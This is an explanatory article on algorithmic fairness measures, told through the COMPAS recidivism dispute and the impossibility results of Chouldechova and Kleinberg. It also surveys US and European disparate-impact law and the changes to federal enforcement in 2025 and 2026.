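# Algorithmic fairness measures and the law and philosophy of disparate impact

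## The COMPAS dispute and the measures that conflict

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when software's predictions about people are fair, particularly between groups such as races or sexes. Computer scientists have proposed many numerical tests, called fairness measures, each of which compares some rate across groups, such as how often the software wrongly flags a person as a risk. American discrimination law has an older vocabulary and recognises two wrongs. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, by explicit classification or by intent. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, which some statutes forbid unless the practice is justified. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether any of the numerical tests captures either legal wrong, and about which of them matters morally. Much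 of that argument goes back to a May 2016 news story about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

### The score and the accusation

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, which renamed itself Equivant in 2017, derives the scores from 137 questions using a formula it keeps secret. Defendants answer some of the questions, and officials fill in the rest from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but none is about race. The main scale runs from 1 to 10 and ranks a person's risk relative to other people, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% risk. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

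Officials in many states and localities use COMPAS scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. In 2016 Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin attached them to the reports that judges read before sentencing. Judges were supposed to use them to identify candidates for probation or treatment, not to lengthen sentences, but one judge, after looking at a defendant's scores, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison.

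That case comes from *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, which alleged that COMPAS was biased against black people. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and searched court and jail records for new arrests over the following two years. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported the counts. It treated medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide for users, supervision agencies are more interested in both than in low scores.

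| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share labelled lower risk | 28% | 48% |
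| Of those labelled higher risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Of those labelled lower risk, share not rearrested | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica's accusation rests on the two middle percentages. A black defendant who was not arrested again was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have been labelled higher risk, and a white defendant who was arrested again was much more likely than a black one to have been labelled low risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores as higher risk, instead of medium and high scores together, 16% of black defendants with no new arrest were still wrongly flagged, against 5% of white ones. The defendants' records do not fully explain the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72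 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

The exact percentages call for some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein 2019) reports an important error in how ProPublica assembled the two-year data sets. Most of the later literature uses ProPublica's published figures. The conflict between the measures is algebraic and would arise in any data where the groups' base rates differ.

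### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a 37-page paper. Its main defence, based on the lower rows of the table, was that a higher-risk label meant much the same for either race, since about six in ten people of either race who received it were arrested again. The company dismissed the error rates ProPublica relied on as being of ["no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency"]. A judge reading a score does not yet know who will reoffend, so a percentage calculated among people who turned out not to reoffend cannot guide the decision. Northpointe called the racial gap in those percentages the natural result of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups whose scores are distributed differently.

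ProPublica conceded that black defendants' higher rate of rearrest would put more of them in the higher-risk category, but said this explained only part of the difference. The software placed 59% of black defendants in that category, though 51% were rearrested, and 35% of white defendants, though 39% were rearrested. The reporters argued that the most likely mistake therefore harmed black defendants and helped white ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the share of defendants in the higher-risk category depends on the cut-off, and a stricter one would lower that share for both races.

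Another of the reporters' arguments was mistaken. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concluded from likelihood ratios of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. In its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a label multiplies the odds of rearrest. The label multiplied the odds by more for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

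None of this turned on a quarrel over the four counts in each column. The two sides divided the same numbers by different totals.

### The measures, from one table

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, invented a simpler case with the same structure. In her paper *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a clinic tests 100 members of each of two social groups, the Greens and the Blues, for a disease. Statisticians call a grid that compares the test results with who actually has the disease a confusion table.

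| | Greens, sick | Greens, healthy | Blues, sick | Blues, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 60 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Test negative | 6 | 14 | 22 | 57 |

Sick people who test positive are true positives, and healthy people who test positive are false positives. Sick people who test negative are false negatives, and healthy people who test negative are true negatives. Hellman also uses the same numbers for a parole decision, with "will reoffend" in place of "sick" and "high risk" in place of "positive". In that version, the Greens stand for black defendants and the Blues for white defendants. All the rates below are calculated from these eight numbers.

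| Rate | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: sick people out of everyone | 66/100 = 66% | 38/100 = 38% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): sick people out of those who test positive | 60/80 = 75% | 16/21 = 76% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV): healthy people out of those who test negative | 14/20 = 70% | 57/79 = 72% |
| False positive rate (FPR): positive results out of all healthy people | 20/34 = 59% | 5/62 = 8% |
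| False negative rate (FNR): negative results out of all sick people | 6/66 = 9% | 22/38 = 58% |
| Share who test positive | 80/100 = 80% | 21/100 = 21% |

Predictive parity, the kind of equality Northpointe defended, requires the PPV to be the same in each group. The test nearly meets it, with PPVs of 75% and 76%. Hellman also uses a stricter standard, equal predictive value, which requires the NPV to match as well. The test comes close to meeting that too.

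Error rate balance, which computer scientists also call equalized odds, requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The test falls far short of this, since it gives false alarms to 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues, and misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues. ProPublica likewise complained that COMPAS had unequal error rates across groups.

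The false positive rate divides the number of false positives by everyone who lacks the trait, here all the healthy people, but this denominator is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides instead by everyone *predicted* to have the trait, which gives 1 − PPV. That is 25% for the Greens and 24% for the Blues, so on the entry's definition the test would have nearly equal false positive rates and there would be hardly any conflict to explain. ProPublica made a similar mistake in its answer to Northpointe, where it wrote that 45% of black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified. The true figure for that group is 37% (805 of 2,174), lower than the 41% (349 of 854) for white defendants rated higher risk, so using the wrong denominator reverses the direction of the disparity.

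Statistical parity is satisfied when the same share of each group gets the favourable result, regardless of who is sick. If a negative result is the favourable one, 20% of Greens and 79% of Blues get it. Chouldechova thinks this measure suits hiring or university admissions, where there may be reason to select the same share of each group, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of crime.

Hellman's own proposal, error ratio parity, requires the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate to be the same in each group. This ratio is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. Dividing the numbers of errors instead would give 20/6 and 5/22. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

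Calibration within groups applies to scores expressed as probabilities. Suppose the clinic reports each positive result as "a 75% chance of disease" and each negative result as "a 30% chance". Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, 75% of people with the first score and 30% of people with the second are sick. This holds exactly for the Greens (60 of 80, and 6 of 20) and closely for the Blues (76% and 28%). Chouldechova uses "calibration" for a weaker condition, that people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. Only the weaker condition applies directly to COMPAS, since its scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, and she found that COMPAS approximately meets it.

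A calibrated score can lack predictive parity when several scores lie above the cut-off. For example, scores of 60% and 90% might both count as high risk, and both might be accurate for each group. If most high-risk Greens score 90% and most high-risk Blues score 60%, the label "high risk" is right far more often about Greens, even though the score is perfectly calibrated.

### Why the measures conflict

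In the clinic example, a positive result is wrong about a quarter of the time for both Greens and Blues. The clinic has 80 positive Greens and 21 positive Blues, so 20 of the 34 healthy Greens get a false alarm, compared with 5 of the 62 healthy Blues. Healthy Greens are more likely to get a false alarm because the sicker group has more positive results and fewer healthy people.

Chouldechova put this into one equation. Write p for the base rate. Then

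FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from the four cells of the confusion table, which are true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). The first factor is the number of people with the trait divided by the number without it, (TP + FN) / (FP + TN). The second is the number of false positives per true positive, FP / TP. The third is the share of people with the trait who test positive, TP / (TP + FN). When the three are multiplied, TP + FN and TP cancel, leaving FP / (FP + TN), which is the false positive rate.

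For the Greens, the three factors are 66/34, 20/60 and 60/66, and their product is 20/34, or 59%. For the Blues, they are 38/62, 5/16 and 16/38, and their product is 5/62, or 8%.

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the second and third factors are equal, so any difference in p must produce a difference in the false positive rate. If the test had a PPV of exactly 75% for the Blues and missed only 9% of sick Blues, as it does with the Greens, the Blues' false positive rate would be about 19%. This improvement would narrow the gap, but the Greens' rate would still be 59%, roughly three times as high.

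By the same calculation, COMPAS's base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates. The actual ratio was about 1.9. It was higher mainly because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants. The base rates therefore made some gap in error rates unavoidable under predictive parity, but they did not determine its exact size or how it was divided between false positives and false negatives.

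A designer has some choice about where the inequality falls. Chouldechova lists three options. The first keeps the PPVs equal and equalises the false positive rates, letting the false negative rates diverge. On the Broward data, this would miss about 70% of the black defendants who were later rearrested, a large loss of accuracy. The second equalises the false negative rates and lets the false positive rates diverge. The third gives up equal PPVs, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. She thinks this third option may be preferable in some cases.

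The equation allows one exception to the conflict. If every positive result is correct in both groups, the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rates are, and the false negative rates can be equal even if the test misses some sick people. But the negative results will be less reliable in the group with more sickness. Making them equally reliable as well requires a test that makes no mistakes.

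### The parallel result for scores

Many tools report a probability rather than a label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the same problem arises for these scores. They require three things of a score: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the trait, and the same average score in both groups among people who lack it. The second and third conditions, which they call balance for the positive and the negative class, extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The clinic's 75% and 30% scores violate both, because sick Greens average 71% and sick Blues 49%, while healthy Greens average 56% and healthy Blues 34%.

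The theorem is that no method of scoring can meet all three conditions except in two special cases. A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of people who lack the trait and y the average score of people who have it. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, a group's overall average score equals its base rate p. Hence

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y).

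The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must also be the same. The only exception is when y = 1 and x = 0, where the division is undefined. In that case, everyone with the trait scores 100% and everyone without it scores 0%.

Equal base rates and perfect prediction are therefore the two exceptions. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the common base rate as their score would satisfy them, but the scores would not distinguish between people. A tool like COMPAS is far from predicting perfectly. ProPublica found that it ranked the risk of two randomly chosen Broward defendants in the right order about 64% of the time.

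Requiring only approximate equality helps little. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, the data must be close to one of the two exceptions. Neither proof depends on a computer having produced the scores, so a judge or parole board that estimated risks by hand would face the same limits.

### What the data count as reoffending

All the COMPAS figures are based on arrests, because researchers cannot observe reoffending itself. For most of its analysis, ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. As Chouldechova points out, FBI statistics show that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did. A few of the 805 black and 349 white defendants counted as false positives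 may have reoffended without being caught.

If the police catch offenders at the same rate in every group, the recorded base rates will be too low for all groups. If they catch offenders at a higher rate in one group than in another, comparisons between the groups will also be misleading, apart from any moral objection to relying on such records. For example, if 10 of the 57 Blues in the low-risk, not-rearrested cell of the parole version of Hellman's table did reoffend, the Blues' base rate rises from 38% to 48% and their false negative rate from 58% to 67%. The PPV stays at 76%, so an auditor who checked only predictive parity would see no change.

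## Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

A county sheriff might use one test to score defendants for release and another to hire deputies, and black people might do equally badly on both. A defendant who challenges the release test generally has to prove that officials meant to disadvantage black people, because the claim falls under the Constitution. Hiring is also subject to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. An applicant can therefore win without proving intent if the hiring test screens out black applicants and the sheriff cannot justify it.

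### Disparate treatment

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds state and local governments, and the Supreme Court reads the Fifth Amendment as binding the federal government in the same way. A rule that explicitly classifies people by race normally faces strict scrutiny, even when officials mean well. The government must show that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which means roughly that no workable race-neutral measure would achieve the same end. California's prisons used to house new inmates with cellmates of their own race for up to 60 days, in the hope of preventing gang violence. Officials argued that the policy should face a less demanding test because it treated all races alike, but in *Johnson v. California* (2005) the Supreme Court held that strict scrutiny applied. Classifications by sex face a less demanding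 review. Hellman argues that some uses of race inside an algorithm are not disparate treatment and so are not subject to strict scrutiny. A defendant who objects to COMPAS cannot point to an explicit racial classification, because none of its questions is about race.

*Washington v. Davis* (1976) is the leading case on intent. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. took a test of verbal ability, which black applicants failed about four times as often as white ones. The Supreme Court held that this disproportionate effect did not violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose, though a court may treat the effect as evidence of such a purpose. The justices worried that judging laws by their effect alone would put a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws in doubt, since many of them burden poor people more than rich ones and therefore black people more than white ones.

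*Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) defined discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many civil service jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on one examination but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Although the legislators knew whom the preference would exclude, the Court held that a claimant must show that the government chose its course at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its harm to the group.

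Direct proof of a discriminatory motive is rare, so courts usually infer it from other evidence. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed evidence that courts can consider, including the history behind a decision, departures from the usual procedure, and what officials said at the time. Occasionally statistics are enough, as in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), where San Francisco officials had refused laundry permits to some 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to all but one of about 80 others.

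Statistical evidence of discrimination has been less successful in criminal cases. Warren McCleskey, a black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for dozens of other factors, the researchers found that defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing black victims. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him 5–4. The Court held that he had not proved that anyone in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose, or that Georgia's legislators had kept the death penalty because of its racial effect.

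The same reasoning would defeat most constitutional complaints about COMPAS. A county that keeps using the score after reading ProPublica's figures knows about the racial gap in false positive rates, but under *Feeney* it is acting only "in spite of" that gap. When Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, he argued that the formula's secrecy and its use of sex violated due process, the guarantee of fair legal procedure. He did not bring an equal protection claim. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting the scores if the scores do not determine the sentence and come with a written warning about their limits.

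Statutes extend the ban on disparate treatment to private parties. An employer who rejects someone because of race violates Title VII and cannot use a compelling interest as a defence. A rejected applicant who lacks direct evidence of discrimination can use the three-step framework from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant first shows that they belong to a protected group and were qualified, and that the employer rejected them and kept looking. The employer then gives a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant tries to prove that this reason is a pretext.

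### Disparate impact

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company confined black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new applicants for the other departments to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. At the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white people and 6% of black people passed a set of tests that included the same two. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well.

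The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose in Duke Power's tests and diploma rule. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a unanimous Supreme Court struck down both requirements anyway, because neither had been shown to relate to job performance. The Court held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Employers could still use tests that measured fitness for the work.

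Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sets out the resulting sequence in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion otherwise hostile to the doctrine.

First, the employee must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, not just that the workforce is unbalanced. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the unskilled jobs went mainly to nonwhite workers and the skilled ones mainly to white workers. The Supreme Court required them to identify which hiring practice had produced the pattern. Congress kept that requirement in 1991 but allowed employees to challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.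 This exception could matter a good deal for hiring software, since a rejected applicant can rarely tell which of a model's hundreds of inputs caused the disparity.

The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII does not define those words, and courts have disagreed about how strict the standard is. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. About 60% of the men and 12% of the women passed. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the cut-off had to reflect the minimum ability needed to do the job successfully, and that it was not enough to show that faster runners made better officers. The authority later met that standard. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*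 (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, describes a trucking company that could not connect its test for drivers to the job. The company had turned away women who failed the test, though many of them had done the work before.

Even a justified practice is unlawful if the employee identifies a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's purpose and the employer refuses to adopt it. For example, a different test might predict job performance just as well while excluding fewer women. The employee again bears the burden of proof at this stage. An employee who wins on disparate impact can obtain a court order and back pay, but not the compensatory and punitive damages that the 1991 Act allows for intentional discrimination.

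### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies set a rough threshold, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, for how large a disparity must be before an employer has to justify it. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 100 white applicants and 50 black applicants take a test, and 60 of the white applicants and 21 of the black applicants pass. The pass rates are 60% and 42%. The black applicants' rate is 70% of the white applicants' rate, so the test fails the four-fifths rule. If three more black applicants had passed, their rate would have been 48%, exactly four-fifths of 60%, and the test would have satisfied the rule.

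The ratio does not account for sample size. If 6 of 10 white applicants and 2 of 5 black applicants pass, the ratio is 67%, but one more black applicant passing would raise it to 100%. If 6,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 5,000 of 10,000 black applicants pass, the ratio is 83% and the test satisfies the rule, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large between groups of that size. The guidelines allow for both problems, and courts usually consider whether a difference is statistically significant. The result also depends on whether the ratio is calculated from passes or failures. A test that 98% of white applicants and 92% of black applicants pass easily satisfies the rule, with a ratio of 94%, but black applicants fail it four times as often.

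The four-fifths rule "is in fact not a legal rule for establishing discrimination", according to Raghavan and Kim in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, although software developers often treat it as the legal standard. They warn that the rule will flag some harmless practices and miss some that deserve scrutiny, and that a developer who trains a model to satisfy the ratio can game it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is far more critical of disparate-impact law than Raghavan and Kim are, but it also lists the rule among suspect methods in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. An employer does not break the law merely because its test falls below four-fifths. The shortfall is evidence for the first step of the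 employee's case, and the employer may still justify the test.

### Which law binds whom

| Decision-maker | Federal law | Does it forbid an unintended, unjustified disparity? |
|---|---|---|
| Court, sheriff or parole board scoring a defendant | Equal protection | No |
| Body that receives federal money | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Not by itself, though agency regulations used to |
| Employer with at least 15 employees, public or private | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Yes |
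| Landlord, home seller or mortgage lender | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Any lender | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed |

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A charity had complained that Texas kept Dallas segregated by giving tax credits for low-income housing mostly to developments in black neighbourhoods. The Court told judges to demand strong proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages but not to car or student loans, so mortgage lenders would still face disparate-impact claims even if the Court decided that the credit statute does not allow them.

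The European counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 and section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, it occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the person applying it cannot justify it. Intent is irrelevant. Under the proportionality test for justification, the practice must pursue a legitimate aim and be an appropriate and necessary means to that aim, so a less harmful way of achieving it counts against the practice. British judges also weigh the aim against the harm to the group. The defendant must prove all of this, whereas an American employee must prove that a better alternative exists. Claimants need not explain why the disadvantage arises. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants failed a promotion test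 disproportionately often, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they could sue without establishing the reason. The British statute applies to many public functions as well as to employers and landlords, but it exempts judicial decisions.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". As the FTC quotes it, the order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of every statute and regulation that includes it. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can stop the government from bringing cases, and agencies can withdraw their own regulations.

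In employment, the main legal argument came in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026. The office disputes the EEOC's reading of Title VII's disparate-impact provision but does not call the provision itself unconstitutional. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, the office argues, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to keep their numbers even across groups, and a government that pushes them to do so violates equal protection. To avoid this result, the office reads Title VII as forbidding only practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job related, and an employee would need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

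This reading is hard to reconcile with the history of the statute. Duke Power's requirements included aptitude tests, and the Supreme Court made the company justify them even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. The office could reply that there was obvious reason to suspect intentional discrimination by a company that had been openly segregated and adopted its tests on the day Title VII took effect. But the 1991 Act treats disparate impact as a separate wrong from intentional discrimination and allows damages only for the latter. Congress also passed the Act partly to return to employers the burden of proving business necessity, which *Wards Cove* had removed. A presumption that tests are job related would again relieve employers of much of that burden.

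The constitutional worry deserves more weight, and opinions differ on how strong the employer's defence is. Burrows answers that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer with a job-related test need not balance its workforce by race. The FTC contends that the defence gives little protection in practice and that racial balancing is the only reliable way to stay out of court. Pauline Kim (Raghavan's co-author) and Olatunde Johnson (a law professor at Columbia) disagree. In the abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the June opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misconstrues the text and purpose of Title VII.

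The Supreme Court has not resolved the matter. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on two of the Court's 2026 decisions, but both concern voting. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, a state had deliberately drawn a majority-minority district, which Burrows considers legally and factually distinct from a race-neutral hiring rule. The office also quotes a remark about tension with "our colorblind Constitution" from *Allen v. Milligan*, an Alabama redistricting case, and inserts "Title VII" in brackets. The office's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

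According to *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*, a post on the law blog The Employer Handbook, the EEOC had requested the Justice Department's opinion and had stopped bringing disparate-impact cases before receiving it. The EEOC has since revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers list their workers by race and sex, which would make disparities harder to spot. It also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The federal government's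 personnel office, OPM, has already removed them from its hiring regulation.

The sharpest change has been in credit. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that removes the "effects test", its standard for disparate impact, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The rule was to take effect about 90 days later, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026). Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits to overturn it, the second by a civil rights group, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

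On June 12 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the credit statute covers only intentional discrimination. In August the FTC announced that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims under any law, though it says it will still pursue lenders who discriminate intentionally. Lina Khan said in 2024, when she chaired the FTC, that every district and appellate court to face the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit statute (quoted in American Banker, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). If Khan was right, the agencies have adopted a reading that no court had accepted as of 2024.

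On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation, which dates back to 2013 (HUD 2026). According to the National Low Income Housing Coalition, the proposal would not replace the regulation and would leave the courts to interpret the Fair Housing Act. The 2015 ruling would stand without the regulation because it interprets the Act itself.

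Title VI is different because its prohibition on disparate impact came only from regulations. The statute forbids recipients of federal money to discriminate by race, and the Supreme Court reads it as covering only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies added rules against disparate impact, but after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred private lawsuits under those rules, only the agencies could enforce them. The Justice Department rescinded its rules in December 2025. The health department did the same on July 24, 2026, without first inviting comments, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The Justice Department's rules had covered courts, police forces and prisons that take its grants, and their repeal removed a federal means of challenging a tool like COMPAS without proof of intent.

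### States and private lawsuits

Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, replied in September 2026 with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite an act of Congress, and that they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights laws. Massachusetts had already applied the theory to an algorithm in July 2025, when its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender whose underwriting model used the loan default rate at each applicant's college. The state alleged that this variable disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants.

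Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. An employee must file a charge with the EEOC before going to court, but does not need the agency to take up the case. The best-known suit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in California in 2023. Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to exclude anyone. She let his disparate-impact claims go ahead and held that a software company may be liable as the agent of the employers who use its product.

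In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, without deciding whether the software discriminates. That claim falls under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts outside California have also held that the Act's disparate-impact provision protects existing employees but not job applicants. In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Michigan man, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM for race discrimination over its use of screening software, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

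## Which legal test, if any, each measure corresponds to

None of the fairness measures is equivalent to the legal test for disparate treatment or disparate impact. They can supply some of the evidence needed by an applicant who sues over screening software, as Arshon Harper did. But they only compare results, whereas a court also asks why a defendant used a practice and whether a better one was available.

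### Statistical parity and the first step

Suppose an employer screens applicants with the test in Hellman's table, with "will quit within a year" in place of "sick", and interviews only those labelled low risk. The employer would interview 20% of Greens and 79% of Blues, a ratio of about 0.25. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, at least 64 of the 100 Greens would have to be labelled low risk. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, which is about eight times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), while courts tend to regard two or three times as significant.

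Statistical parity resembles the comparison that opens a disparate-impact case under Title VII. Showing a disparity is not enough for plaintiffs to win, because the employer can still justify the practice that caused it, and the plaintiffs may then have to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Nachbar therefore calls "disparate impact" a misleading term in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), because it sounds like a ground of liability, but the disparity only triggers an inquiry into the employer's reasons.

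Equal selection rates do not guarantee that an employer will avoid liability either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 23% of all black candidates and 14% of all white candidates, so the process as a whole favoured black candidates. The Supreme Court still let black employees who had failed the test sue over it, because Title VII protects individuals and not just a group's overall share of the jobs.

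### Predictive value and business necessity

In the table, about 75% of those labelled high risk in each group quit within a year, compared with about 30% of those labelled low risk, so the score predicts quitting in both groups. These figures could help the employer justify the disparity, because the Uniform Guidelines accept evidence that a test predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of job performance. The employer would also have to show that staying for a year matters to the job.

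This defence does not strictly require equal predictive value, since a test can be useful for both groups but more useful for one. But the Guidelines contain a provision on test fairness that comes close to calibration. Under it, if one group characteristically scores lower but its members do not perform correspondingly worse at work, using the test may unfairly deny them opportunities. Chouldechova notes that specialists in educational and psychological testing have long used a similar standard, calling a well-calibrated test free from predictive bias.

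A gap in selection rates and evidence of good prediction could both be relevant at different steps of a Title VII case. Northpointe and ProPublica, by contrast, presented their figures as rival answers to the same question.

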